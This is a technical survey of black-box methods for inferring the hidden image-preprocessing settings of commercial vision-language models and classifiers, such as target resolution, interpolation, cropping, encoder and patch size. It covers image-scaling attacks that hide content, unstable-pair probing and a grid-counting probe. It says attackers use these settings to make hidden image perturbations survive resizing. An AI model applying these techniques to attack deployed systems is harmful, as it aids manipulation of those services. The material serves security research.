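# Recovering the hidden image settings of commercial multimodal models by querying them

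## How a commercial model prepares an image, and what stays hidden

A multimodal model is an AI system that accepts images as well as text. Researchers also call these vision-language models. The best-known commercial ones, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, take a picture and a written question and return a written answer. Before any of these models processes an uploaded image, the provider's software changes it. The changes can include shrinking the image, adding blank borders, trimming the edges or dividing it into several pieces. These steps make up the preprocessing pipeline, and the result goes to the vision encoder, the neural network that turns pixels into numerical descriptions.

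Providers publish some of the pipeline's settings but not others. An outsider can try to infer the missing ones by sending specially designed images and studying the answers. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to several GPT and Claude models. The paper reports recovering the size to which one model resizes its images, and the size of the pieces into which several models cut them, using only answers to a counting question.

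### From the file to the prepared image

When a user sends a JPEG photograph that is 1,024 pixels on each side, the first step is to decode it, which turns the compressed file back into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out that the JPEG standard does not require all decoders to produce identical pixels. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of small mismatches between the software used in training and in deployment, found that three common libraries (OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg) produce slightly different pixels from the same file, partly because some of them use a mathematical shortcut to run faster. A provider may also make other changes at this stage. Anthropic's developer guide *Coordinates and bounding boxes* mentions format conversion and orientation correction.

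Resizing comes next. To shrink or enlarge an image, software has to compute pixel values at positions where the original has none, and the rule it follows is the interpolation method. Three methods matter most here:

- Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the value of the closest original pixel.
- Bilinear interpolation averages the four surrounding pixels, with more weight on the closer ones.
- Bicubic interpolation draws on a block of sixteen pixels and weights them along a cubic curve, which usually keeps edges sharper.

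The choice of interpolation method can change an image a great deal. Suppose part of the photograph consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, and the pipeline halves the image's width. Nearest-neighbour interpolation keeps one column out of every two, turning the stripes solid black or solid white. Bilinear interpolation averages the two columns and gives an even grey. Bicubic interpolation also gives grey, so an investigator would need a subtler pattern to distinguish it from bilinear.

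Resizing methods with the same name can give different results in different software packages, according to *SysNoise*, which covers six resizing options from Pillow and five from OpenCV. The difference is hard to see in ordinary photographs, but *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) found it large enough to cause wrong predictions. Counting every kind of mismatch in its benchmark, *SysNoise* reports accuracy drops of up to 9.97% in image classification and 10.67% in object detection. These are worst cases from older kinds of vision system, so they are weak evidence of how much changing only the resizing method would reduce a vision-language model's accuracy.

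Many vision encoders also expect a square image, but most photographs are not square. The pipeline can stretch the image, pad it with blank pixels, or crop whatever lies outside the square. Padding an image to a square is called letterboxing. *Prismatic VLMs* (2024), a comparison of design choices for vision-language models, found that stretching and letterboxing performed about equally well with SigLIP, a widely used encoder. In *Res-Bench* (2025), however, researchers added plain white borders to images of 224 and 448 pixels and found that a moderate border improved the models' performance, while an excessive one reduced it.

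The size of the prepared image depends on which of two designs the provider has chosen. A fixed-resolution pipeline resizes every image to a square of one size, the target resolution (S, the side of the square in pixels). Google's open model Gemma 3 resizes each image to 896 × 896 pixels before encoding it, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A dynamic-resolution pipeline keeps an image at or near its own size and shrinks it only when it exceeds some limit. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes this design in Qwen3-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, whose encoder takes images at their native resolution and produces a description whose length varies with that resolution.

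Tiling falls between these two designs. It divides a large image into fixed-size squares and encodes each one separately. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) describes a typical arrangement, with up to twelve tiles of 448 × 448 pixels plus a snapshot of the whole image shrunk to the size of one tile. The number of tiles depends on the size of the upload, but the snapshot is always the same size, so an investigator who tests such a system may find signs of both designs in its answers.

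### From patches to words

The vision encoder cuts the prepared image into small, non-overlapping squares called patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The patch size (P) is the side length of a patch in pixels.

Suppose the pipeline resizes the 1,024-pixel photograph to S = 512, and the encoder then cuts it into patches of P = 16. Each side holds 512 / 16 = 32 patches, so the image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches. Resizing also halves the width and height of everything in the picture, so a road sign that was 60 pixels wide in the upload is now 30 pixels wide, a little less than two patches. Each patch covers a 32-pixel square of the original photograph.

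With the same patch size, a dynamic-resolution pipeline that did not resize the photograph would produce 64 × 64 = 4,096 patches, and the sign would still be 60 pixels wide. A third possibility is S = 448 and P = 14, which again gives 32 × 32 patches, each 32 pixels wide in the original. These settings cut the photograph along the same lines as S = 512 and P = 16. The two pairs differ only in the finer effects of resizing, so a test that depends only on where the cuts fall cannot distinguish them.

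Many models then merge neighbouring patches. In Qwen3-VL, a small network called the merger compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one image token, a unit of image content that the language model can accept. This would turn the 1,024 patches in the worked example into 256 image tokens. Other models combine more patches into each token or do not merge them at all. The table below compares five open models, using the descriptions in *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*, *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) and *VTCBench* (2025). The remaining figures are calculated.

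| Model | Prepared image (pixels) | Patch size | Patches | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 336 × 336 | 14 | 576 | 576 |
| InternVL3.5, single view | 448 × 448 | 14 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 | 14 | 4,096 | 256 |
| Kimi-VL, given an 896-pixel square | 896 × 896 | 14 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-VL, given an 896-pixel square | 896 × 896 | 16 | 3,136 | 784 |

An accurate count of image tokens is not enough to determine the patch size. Gemma 3 and Kimi-VL divide the same square image into 4,096 patches, but Gemma 3 passes 256 tokens to its language model and Kimi-VL passes 1,024. InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 pass on the same number of tokens from images that differ fourfold in area.

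In the last step, the language model writes an answer from the image tokens and the user's question. It cannot access the uploaded file, so if resizing blurred away a detail, or an edge fell in the gap between two patches, the model has to answer without that information. These losses depend on the settings, which makes it possible to infer the settings from outside. Hu and colleagues, for instance, found that models' accuracy at counting the cells of a coloured grid drops sharply at regular intervals of cell size.

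### What an outsider controls and sees

An outsider has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights, code or internal activations. Hu and colleagues also assume that the outsider receives only text, without two aids that attackers on open models often use. These are gradients, which show how the output would respond to a small change in each pixel, and logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each candidate for the next word.

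The outsider controls the input almost completely. They can choose the image's dimensions, the colour of every pixel and the wording of the question, and they can repeat a query as often as their budget allows. Some providers also offer a coarse image-quality setting. OpenAI's `detail` parameter changes how it resizes the image. Google's equivalent, described in *Media resolution*, caps the number of image tokens instead of setting a size in pixels. For Gemini 3 and 4 models, the cap is 280 tokens at the low setting and 1,120 at the high one.

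The outsider gets back an answer and, with some providers, a count of the tokens billed for the image, but never the prepared image itself. Anthropic and OpenAI publish resizing rules for their current models, but neither names an interpolation method in its guides. Hu and colleagues also observed that commercial models can give different answers to an identical query even at temperature 0, which is supposed to remove randomness. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence, and an investigator has to look for patterns across many answers.

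A model's text answers can reveal whether its pipeline crops images. Hu and colleagues suggest placing bright markers or a few letters within several pixels of each border and asking the model to report them. If the pipeline trims the edges, the markers will be missing or cut off, and the model should misreport them systematically. Patch size and target resolution are harder to recover, because questions about the picture's content don't reveal them directly.

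Hu and colleagues call their method a "model-stealing attack", though it recovers far less than that term usually implies. Stealing a model usually means recovering its weights or its behaviour. In the early work they cite, researchers collected a target's labels or probabilities and trained a "knockoff" model to reproduce them. The largest Qwen3-VL model has 235 billion parameters, whereas someone who learns that a system resizes images to 512 pixels and cuts them into 16-pixel patches has learned two integers, which are not enough to run or imitate the system. The closer precedent, and one that Hu and colleagues also claim for their work, is property inference, in which an attacker extracts details of a model's design from its responses or from side channels such as response time.

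Because there are few settings to recover, the task is also easier than copying a model, which would require estimating billions of unknown numbers. Developers tend to inherit their pipelines from the same few training recipes, so each setting has few plausible values. The five models in the table, for example, use only two patch sizes. An investigator can often find the right settings by ruling out a handful of candidates, but this list can mislead if a provider has picked something unusual.

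Attackers want these settings so that the small, deliberate changes they hide in an image survive resizing. Developers need the resized dimensions to interpret coordinates. On its standard tier, Claude shrinks a 1920 × 1080 screenshot to 1456 × 819 and returns positions in the smaller image, so a program that clicks on the unconverted position will miss. Gemini avoids this by reporting positions on a scale from 0 to 1,000, as Google's *Image understanding* explains. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Inference providers*, a user of a hosted copy of Qwen2.5-VL reported the same trouble with coordinates. The reply called the hosted part "a black box" and proposed running the model's public preprocessing code locally, which works only because the model is open.

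Researchers need the settings to reproduce one another's results. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* noted in 2019 that model authors seldom describe their resizing method. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) found that one input size gives different token counts in different open models, so its researchers logged the counts inside each model. Nobody outside the provider can do this with a closed model. Auditors want to check that a service does what its operator claims. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, describes in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* tests for other companies that host its open models, including one for image preprocessing. Bills can also give users reason to doubt an operator's claims. In *Incorrect Image Token Calculation Results in Overcharging*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that a 384 × 128 image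 was billed as 1,032 tokens when the documented rule gave 258. This is a single unverified complaint, but the charge is exactly four times the expected one, which would fit a pipeline that cut the image into four tiles.

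## Experiments on image classifiers with known settings

Researchers tried to recover the settings of image classifiers before anyone tried it with multimodal chat models. A classifier takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "wolf" or "sheep". It normally returns the same label each time it receives the same file, so an investigator can learn something from a single query. Many open classifiers also have published preprocessing settings, so investigators can check their inferences against the true values.

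The methods in this section all work by guess and check. The investigator lists plausible settings, builds images that should get a particular answer if one of the guesses is right, and sends them to the classifier.

### Pictures that appear only at the right size

In an early experiment, *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) built images whose content changes when software shrinks them. A person looking at the full-size file sees a sheep, while the classifier receives a wolf. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) explains that this is possible because most scaling algorithms use only a small share of the original pixels. An attacker who knows the scaling algorithm and the target size can change just those pixels.

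The commercial services that Xiao and colleagues wanted to test disclosed neither the target size nor the scaling method. A hidden picture appears only if the service shrinks the image the way the attacker assumed, so the researchers could use hidden pictures to test for the settings. They listed 100 target sizes (201 to 300 pixels), two software libraries and three interpolation methods, for 600 combinations in total. In each test image they hid four pictures (a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat), each made for a different combination. If the service labelled the image "zebra", the settings behind the zebra were probably right. Testing all 600 combinations took 150 queries.

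They inferred a target size of 227 pixels for Microsoft Azure, 256 for Baidu, and 224 for Aliyun and Tencent. They also inferred that Baidu uses bicubic interpolation and the other three use bilinear.

Xiao and colleagues had no published settings to compare with the inferred ones, so they tested them indirectly. They used the inferred settings to hide a sheep in each of 935 new images. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled all of them as a sheep or a goat, and Azure tagged more than 60% of them as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. The inferred settings must therefore have been close to the real ones, at least for Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent. The test could still have missed other steps, such as a crop after resizing that trimmed only the edges of the sheep.

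The size of the test image also affects what an investigator can learn. Quiring and colleagues point out that two common libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, in effect use nearest-neighbour interpolation whenever the scaling factor is an odd whole number. Shrinking a 672-pixel image to 224 pixels is a factor of three, so the libraries' bilinear and nearest-neighbour methods would give the same result, and an investigator could not tell from the model's answers which one was used.

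### Finding an unstable pair

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, developed a more general method that also covers cropping and JPEG compression. They wanted the settings because attacks on a classifier work much better once the attacker knows how it preprocesses images. Their method assumes that the investigator can send ordinary image files of any size and gets back only a label.

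The method starts with an "unstable pair", two almost identical images that get different labels. The images lie just on either side of the boundary where the classifier's answer changes. A small random change to both will probably push them onto the same side, giving them the same label. The pair is therefore a sensitive test of whether a change to the upload reaches the classifier.

Two binary searches produce the pair. Suppose the investigator starts with a photograph of a wolf and one of a sheep. A program mixes them by taking each pixel at random from one photograph or the other, and the investigator asks the classifier to label the mixture. The mixture then replaces whichever image has the same label, so the two images still have different labels but differ in about half as many pixels. After enough rounds they differ in a single pixel. The investigator then repeatedly averages that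 pixel's two values and queries again, until they are one step apart on the scale from 0 to 255.

A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so halving the difference exactly each time would take about 16 queries, plus at most 8 for the pixel's value. Random mixing doesn't halve the difference exactly, and larger images need more rounds. Sitawarin and colleagues put the total at about 40 queries, depending on the image size.

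### Testing a guess

Next, the investigator guesses a pipeline, for example that the service crops a 256 × 256 image to its central 224 × 224 pixels. If the guess is right, the outer 16 pixels on each side never reach the classifier, so the investigator can repaint them in both images of the pair without affecting its output.

Other pipelines discard information in less obvious places, so Sitawarin and colleagues use a simple trial-and-error program. It picks a random pixel, changes it by one step and runs the guessed pipeline on the result. The program keeps the change if the prepared image is exactly the same as before, and undoes it otherwise. After many repetitions, the altered image differs considerably from the original, but the guessed pipeline would still turn both into the same prepared image. The program runs on the investigator's own computer without querying the classifier.

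The investigator then sends the two altered images. If the guess is right, the classifier receives exactly the same input as before, so neither label can change. If the guess is wrong, some of the alterations will probably reach the classifier, and at least one label is likely to change.

A wrong guess could also leave the labels unchanged by luck, so Sitawarin and colleagues use a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is that the guess is wrong. If a wrong guess has probability *p* of changing at least one label in a single trial, the chance that it changes none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. They accept a guess only when this chance is 1% or less, which takes two trials if *p* is 0.9 and seven if *p* is 0.5. Larger alterations raise *p* and so reduce the number of trials needed.

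This calculation depends on how wrong the guess is. In the cropping example, suppose the service keeps only the central 200 pixels. Repainting the outer 16 will never change a label, so the guess of 224 passes every trial despite being wrong. Sitawarin and colleagues use a binary search to find the crop size at which the results switch, since every guess that is too large passes and guesses that are too small tend to fail.

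For other settings, the investigator has to test guesses one at a time, and the 1% threshold applies to each guess separately. Someone who tries 600 wrong guesses could therefore expect up to six false matches. When the list is long, it makes sense to retest any guess that passes, using new altered images.

### Pipelines with several steps

Real pipelines usually combine several steps. Sitawarin and colleagues recover them in order, first treating everything after the first step as part of the classifier. Once they know the first step, they include it in the simulation and guess the next one.

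Some sequences of resizing and cropping are practically interchangeable. Resizing a 1,024-pixel square image to 256 pixels and then keeping the central 224 gives nearly the same result as cropping the original to its central 896 pixels and resizing that to 224. An investigator may recover either description. Both predict what the classifier receives about equally well, so a correct answer need not match the provider's code. The hidden-picture test from which Xiao and colleagues inferred 256 pixels for Baidu might also have detected only the resizing and missed a later crop. Sitawarin and colleagues note that ResNet classifiers, a widely used family, almost always resize to 256 pixels and then crop to 224.

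Once the settings are known, an investigator can often send images that are already prepared, and so control exactly which pixels the classifier receives. This works when a step is idempotent, meaning that applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. Resizing to 224 pixels is idempotent because it leaves an image of that size unchanged. Idempotence also lets the investigator check a guess about the settings by comparing the answers for an image and its prepared version, which should match if the guess is correct. Hu and colleagues use a related comparison to choose between target resolutions for multimodal models.

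A chain of steps can fail to be idempotent even if each step is. In the ResNet pipeline, for example, the service enlarges a prepared 224-pixel image to 256 pixels and crops it a second time. The investigator can prevent this by putting a 16-pixel border around the prepared image. This makes it 256 pixels wide, so the resizing does nothing and the crop removes only the border. Some programs, such as compression and denoising tools based on neural networks, aren't idempotent at all, and adding a border doesn't solve the problem for them.

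### Results on hosted models

Sitawarin and colleagues tried the extraction on classifiers hosted on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They chose it because most of its models come with preprocessing metadata, so they could check their results. For each experiment they randomly sampled ten models trained on ImageNet-1k, a standard dataset of images in 1,000 categories.

| Setting to recover | Range of guesses | Queries (mean ± standard deviation) |
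|---|---|---|
| Resizing, any size | 200 to 800 pixels | 632 ± 543 |
| Centre crop | 0% to 100% | 52.0 ± 1.3 |
| JPEG compression | quality 50 to 100 | 70.0 ± 22.8 |
| Resizing, typical sizes only | seven sizes, two interpolation methods | 48.7 ± 6.8 |

These query counts are small for model stealing. Sitawarin and colleagues cite earlier work in which copying a very simple network of about 1,000 parameters took between 1,000 and 10 million queries.

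The difference between the two resizing rows comes from prior knowledge. An investigator who knows nothing about a model has to consider 601 sizes, or 1,202 combinations with just two interpolation methods. Sitawarin and colleagues call a pipeline typical if at least two different models use it. The typical sizes were 224, 248, 256, 288, 299, 384 and 512 pixels, which give only 14 candidates with bilinear and bicubic interpolation. With this shorter list, the average number of queries fell by a factor of 13.

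The saving in the guessing stage alone was probably even larger. If the totals include the 40 or so queries for the unstable pair, as they appear to, that stage shrank from roughly 590 queries to about 9. The number of queries for unrestricted resizing varies widely because the search stops at the first guess that passes, so the number depends on where the right answer is in the list.

The metadata make this stronger evidence than the results of Xiao and colleagues, who could confirm their inferences only by launching attacks. But ten models per experiment is a small sample, and the published table gives query counts rather than error rates. All the models were also ImageNet classifiers, which tend to have standard pipelines.

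The saving also depends on the true setting being on the list, and lists go out of date. The open multimodal models described earlier prepare images at 336, 448 or 896 pixels. None of these sizes is in the range that Xiao and colleagues searched or among the seven typical sizes, and 896 is also outside the wider range of 200 to 800.

### Picking the encoder from a list

Fu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Encoder Inference*, used guess and check to identify a whole component, the vision encoder. Developers often build a service on a public encoder without saying which one, so the investigator tries to work out which of a list of candidates the service uses.

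For each candidate encoder, Fu and colleagues started with random noise and adjusted it until the encoder gave it almost the same numerical description as an ordinary photograph. Other encoders should produce quite different descriptions of the noise. If the service uses this candidate, it should tend to give both images the same label. The researchers made five noise images for each of ten photographs, so every candidate had 50 chances to match. They calculated how many standard deviations each candidate's score lay above the candidates' average. They named an encoder only if it was the only one above 1.7, and otherwise reported that no candidate fitted.

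They tested 18 image-classification services of their own, combining six encoders with three datasets. The method identified the encoder in 16 cases and returned no candidate in the other two. Making the noise images took about a million queries to each candidate encoder, at an estimated cost of $100. The service would receive only about 310 queries for six candidates (300 noise images and the ten photographs).

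Some of the 16 successes rest on very little evidence. In a food-recognition service built on CLIP ViT-L/14, the right encoder matched on one of 50 images (2%) and the others on none, whereas in a service built on ResNet-34, the right encoder matched on 52% of the images and the others on 2% or less. The food-recognition result still scored 2.04 standard deviations, because when five of the six candidates match on no images, the sixth always gets that score, whether it matches on one image or all 50.

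Fu and colleagues also tested the method on six services with the true encoder removed from the list. It made one wrong identification, for the same ResNet-34 service. The published scores suggest that a single chance match caused the error. Without the right encoder, one remaining candidate scored 2% and the other four scored zero, which put the first 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, just over the threshold. They claim in their introduction that the method never produces false positives, even when the true encoder is missing, but this result contradicts that. An investigator would do better to require a minimum number of matches as well.

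### Why chat models are harder

The most serious problem with applying these methods to a commercial chat model is that it may give different answers to the same query. The search for an unstable pair assumes a sharp boundary between two labels. If the model's answers vary, the boundary becomes a zone in which one answer gradually becomes more likely than the other. Two images that differ by one step in one pixel would have almost the same chance of each answer, so there might be no unstable pair to find.

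Even with a usable pair, random changes in the answers would make the investigator reject correct guesses. Each trial needs two unchanged answers. If 10% of answers near the boundary change at random, a correct guess passes a single trial 81% of the time and seven trials in a row only 23% of the time. Repeating every query and taking the majority answer would help, but it would multiply the number of queries.

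The problem of free-text answers is easier to deal with. The model may answer "a wolf" once and "a grey dog-like animal" the next time, and the investigator has to decide whether these count as the same label. Asking for a yes or no, or for a number, mostly solves this.

Pipelines have also become more complicated. A dynamic-resolution pipeline may leave a small image at its original size. If it discards nothing, the investigator can't safely alter anything, so the unstable-pair test can't run. A larger image could trigger resizing, but the investigator would then have to guess the rule that determines the new size rather than a single number.

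Later researchers have applied parts of this approach to multimodal models. Fu and colleagues tried their encoder test on LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open chat model that answers in free text. They asked the model to rate, from 0 to 1, how similar each noise image was to the matching photograph. Of seven candidate encoders, the right one averaged 0.73 and the others between 0.57 and 0.66, and only the right one passed the threshold. When they removed it from the candidates, the method correctly named none. The encoder's name, CLIP ViT-L/14-336px, includes its patch size (14) and input resolution (336 pixels), so identifying an encoder can reveal several settings at once. However, this is one success on one open model, and the method can't identify an encoder that a company has trained itself and kept private, because that encoder won't be among the candidates.

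*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes testing production systems with patterns such as checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges. Different scaling methods leave different traces in these patterns, including blurring and false colours. Trail of Bits, a security firm, reports that this was "typically" enough to identify both the algorithm and the software library. It gives no query counts or error rates, so its account shows that the approach can work on commercial systems but not how often. It also calls for better fingerprinting methods.

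None of these tests of scaling and cropping can measure patch size. The method of Sitawarin and colleagues detects a step by the information that step discards, and cutting an image into patches discards no pixels. Hu and colleagues, who cite neither *Preprocessors Matter!* nor *Seeing is Not Believing*, instead looked for a question that becomes harder when the edges in a picture line up with the edges of the patches. Because the answers were inconsistent, they asked it roughly 48,000 times.

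## The mathematics of the grid-counting probe

Hu and colleagues recover the settings in three stages. They first send coloured grids with many cell sizes and look for regular drops in the model's counting accuracy. If no drops appear, they place the grids on a larger black canvas, which should make them appear if the provider resizes every image to one size. Finally, they try to work out that size.

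### Where the valleys should fall

The test image is a grid of N × N square cells, each D pixels wide as sent. Each cell's red, green and blue values are randomly 0 or 255, giving eight possible colours. The investigator asks the model for the size of the grid. Acc(N, D) is the share of N × N grids with D-pixel cells for which the model answers correctly. Hu and colleagues mostly use N = 6. They reuse the same colour patterns at every cell size, so a drop in accuracy at one size can't come from an unlucky set of colours.

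Two neighbouring cells get the same colour one time in eight, which hides the edge between them. But a whole grid line disappears only if all six pairs of cells along it match. A 6 × 6 grid has ten interior lines, so a line disappears in about one image in 26,000, and the right answer is almost always visible.

The grid also has to be small enough for the model to count it reliably, because accuracy that is already near zero cannot drop much further. Earlier models often miscounted even small grids, and *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports average accuracies of 60.83% for rows and 70.53% for columns. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, asked newer models to copy out coloured grids cell by cell. GPT-5-mini copied 97.3% of 6 × 6 grids without a mistake, but none of the 9 × 9 grids. Copying is harder than counting, so the copying results are only a rough guide to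 the right N.

Suppose that the image reaches the vision encoder at its original size and that the grid starts in the top-left corner. The cell edges are at 0, D, 2D and so on, and the patch edges are at 0, P, 2P and so on. Every cell edge falls on a patch edge exactly when

D = kP, where k is a whole number.

Under this condition, called patch-size matching, no patch contains a cell edge, so each is a solid colour. Hu and colleagues predict that the model will then miscount, so accuracy should drop sharply at every multiple of P, forming an accuracy valley.

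With 16-pixel patches and 48-pixel cells, the five interior lines in each direction are at 48, 96, 144, 192 and 240 pixels, all patch edges. With 50-pixel cells, the lines fall 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels inside a patch. Some cell sizes are only partly aligned with the patches. With 40-pixel cells (two and a half patches wide), the second and fourth lines fall on patch edges and the other three in the middle of a patch. An investigator might therefore see shallow dips halfway between the main valleys.

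A dynamic-resolution pipeline may also resize the image slightly, which would widen the valleys. Suppose it rounds each side to the nearest multiple of 32 pixels. Six 50-pixel cells make a 300-pixel image, which the pipeline shrinks to 288 pixels, so each cell becomes 48 pixels wide. Every cell size from 46 to 50 pixels ends up at 48, so all five would share one valley. The spacing between valleys would still be 16 pixels.

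Moving the grid can test this explanation. If the investigator shifts a grid of 48-pixel cells by 8 pixels to the right and 8 down, every line lands in the middle of a patch, and the valley should disappear. If it stays, something else about 48-pixel cells must be causing it. Shifts of this size can have a large effect. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026) describes moving pages of text in 2-pixel steps across the 16-pixel patches of DeepSeek-OCR, a text-reading model. For nearly all the high-error samples in the range it examined, at least one position brought the error close to zero. However, it attributes those errors to characters split between patches, whereas Hu and colleagues predict that counting is harder when the grid aligns with the patches and nothing is split. The result supports the idea that patch position matters, but not their specific prediction.

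### When every image becomes the same size

In a fixed-resolution pipeline, changing the cell size D of a plain grid doesn't change the final size of the cells. The pipeline resizes the image from ND pixels wide to S pixels, so each cell ends up S/N pixels wide. With S = 512 and N = 6, that is 85⅓ pixels. The accuracy curve should therefore have no regular valleys. A curve without valleys suggests a fixed-resolution pipeline but doesn't prove it, since strong smoothing during resizing could also remove them, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

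In the second stage, the investigator places the grid in the top-left corner of a black square canvas L pixels wide. The pipeline now multiplies every length by S/L, and L stays the same while D changes. The effective cell size, meaning the width of a cell when it reaches the encoder, is

D_eff = SD/L.

The valleys should appear when this equals a multiple of the patch size. Setting SD/L = kP gives D = k × PL/S, so the period, or spacing between valleys, is

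T(L) = PL/S.

With S = 512 and P = 16, the period is L/32. The table gives the predictions for a 6 × 6 grid, whose cells can be at most L/6 pixels wide.

| Canvas size L | Period T(L) | Largest cell that fits | Aligned whole-pixel cell sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 14 | 74 | 14, 28, 42, 56, 70 |
| 480 | 15 | 80 | 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 |
| 500 | 15.625 | 83 | none |
| 512 | 16 | 85 | 16, 32, 48, 64, 80 |
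| 544 | 17 | 90 | 17, 34, 51, 68, 85 |

The 500-pixel canvas is a poor choice because the smallest whole number that is a multiple of 15.625 is 125, and six cells of that width would need 750 pixels. A 47-pixel cell is only an eighth of a pixel wider than three periods, so the far edge of the grid is less than a pixel out of place. A 62- or 63-pixel cell differs from four periods by half a pixel, and the error grows to 3 pixels by the sixth cell. The investigator might therefore see valleys near 47 and 78 but not near 62, and wrongly conclude that there is no regular period.

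The way the valleys move across canvas sizes is better evidence than any single curve. Patch-size matching predicts that a valley at 42-pixel cells on a 448-pixel canvas will move to 45, 48 and 51 pixels as the canvas grows to 480, 512 and 544. If the model simply counted badly whenever cells were 42 pixels wide, the valley would stay at 42 on every canvas.

However, the number of valleys is limited. A grid fits only if ND ≤ L, so k can be at most S/(NP), whatever the canvas size. With N = 6, the investigator can see at most five valleys if S/P = 32, and at most two if S/P = 16, as for a 224-pixel image cut into 14-pixel patches.

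The later valleys also give the most precise estimate of the ratio. On a 448-pixel canvas, the first valley falls at 14 pixels for a ratio of 32 and at about 14.5 for a ratio of 31, which are hard to tell apart when cell sizes are whole pixels. By the fifth valley, the predictions are 70 and about 72.3 pixels, a gap of about 2.3 pixels.

### Testing whether a period is real

Accuracy varies from one cell size to the next by chance. With 1,200 images per size, the standard error is at most 1.4 percentage points, and with 200 it is at most 3.5. Errors this small can't hide a deep valley, but someone judging the curve by eye may see a pattern that isn't there, so Hu and colleagues use a statistical test.

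For each candidate period T, the test divides the cell sizes into multiples of T and all the others. It compares the two groups using a version of Welch's t-statistic, which allows the groups to have different amounts of variation. In its standard form, this is

t(T) = (m₁ − m₂) / √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂),

where m₁, v₁ and n₁ are the average accuracy, the variance and the number of cell sizes among the multiples of T, and m₂, v₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for the rest. A large negative value means that the multiples of T have unusually low accuracy.

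A permutation test then estimates how often chance would produce a value this low. The investigator shuffles the accuracies among the cell sizes, recalculates t(T), and repeats this many times. If b of m shuffles give a value at least as low as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). Adding 1 to both counts keeps the p-value above zero. With 9,999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0001. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software tools omit this correction and so understate the p-value by about 1/m.

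Having few multiples of T also limits how small the p-value can be. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which the formula is exact, including that the shuffles differ from one another. For this test, two shuffles count as the same if they assign the same accuracies to the multiples of T. Suppose the investigator tries 40 cell sizes and only two are multiples of T. There are 780 ways to choose two accuracies from 40, so no number of shuffles can justify a p-value below about 0.0013. With three multiples, there are 9,880 ways, and the limit is about 0.0001.

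A wrong period can also pass the test if it is related to the right one. Suppose accuracy is 90% at every cell size from 25 to 90 pixels, except at the multiples of 14 (28, 42, 56, 70 and 84), where it is 40%. For T = 14, the difference between the groups is 50 percentage points. T = 21 still gives a difference of 31 points, because two of its three multiples in this range (42, 63 and 84) are also multiples of 14. In real data the difference may be larger, because a 63-pixel cell is four and a half periods wide and so partly aligned. The t-statistic also depends on the variation within each group, so a wrong period with a few similar, low accuracies can score better than the true period if accuracy varies among the true period's multiples.

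Twice the true period is even harder to rule out. In the same example, the multiples of 28 (28, 56 and 84) are all valleys, and the difference is 48 points. Hu and colleagues tested Claude for periods from 8 to 27 pixels, so they never had to distinguish 14 from 28. The curve can distinguish them, because a period of 28 doesn't explain the valleys at 42 and 70. The investigator should look for a period whose multiples are all valleys and include every valley.

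Testing 20 candidates at the 1% level would produce a false positive about one time in five if the tests were independent, so a p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence. The shuffling also assumes that, without a real period, any accuracy could equally well have occurred at any cell size, which would be untrue if the model counted large cells better than small ones. Comparing the accuracy at each cell size with the accuracy at the sizes next to it would remove most of a gradual trend.

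### One ratio, many possible settings

The period on a padded canvas depends on S and P only through their ratio. Rearranging the formula gives

S/P = L/T(L).

A period of 14 on a 448-pixel canvas therefore means S/P = 32. This fits a 512-pixel image with 16-pixel patches, but it also fits 448 with 14, 480 with 15, 544 with 17, 256 with 8 and 1,024 with 32. All of these pairs give the same period on every canvas.

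Testing more canvases confirms the ratio but cannot determine S and P individually. Moving the grid or changing N doesn't help either, because the pipeline scales these lengths by the same factor.

The problem doesn't arise when a dynamic-resolution pipeline keeps the image at its original size. In that case, D_eff = D and the period is P.

### Choosing between target resolutions

The third stage is a consistency test based on idempotence, so it depends on the resizing as well as on where the patch edges fall. The investigator asks the model about the original image and about copies resized to each candidate S. The provider's resizing step leaves a copy at the true S unchanged. If the investigator's resizing matches the provider's, the model's answers about that copy should usually agree with its answers about the original.

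A copy at the wrong size is resized twice, once on the investigator's computer and again by the provider. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, shows that resizing in two steps generally gives a different result from resizing once. With common methods, even halving an image twice doesn't generally equal shrinking it to a quarter in one step. So the wrong copy should reach the encoder with slightly different pixels, and some of the answers should change.

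To compare candidates a and b, the investigator counts the images for which only one copy gives the same answer as the original. Yₐ is the number of wins for a and Y_b the number for b. Images for which both copies match, or neither does, are ties and drop out. The test statistic is

z = (Yₐ − Y_b) / √(Yₐ + Y_b).

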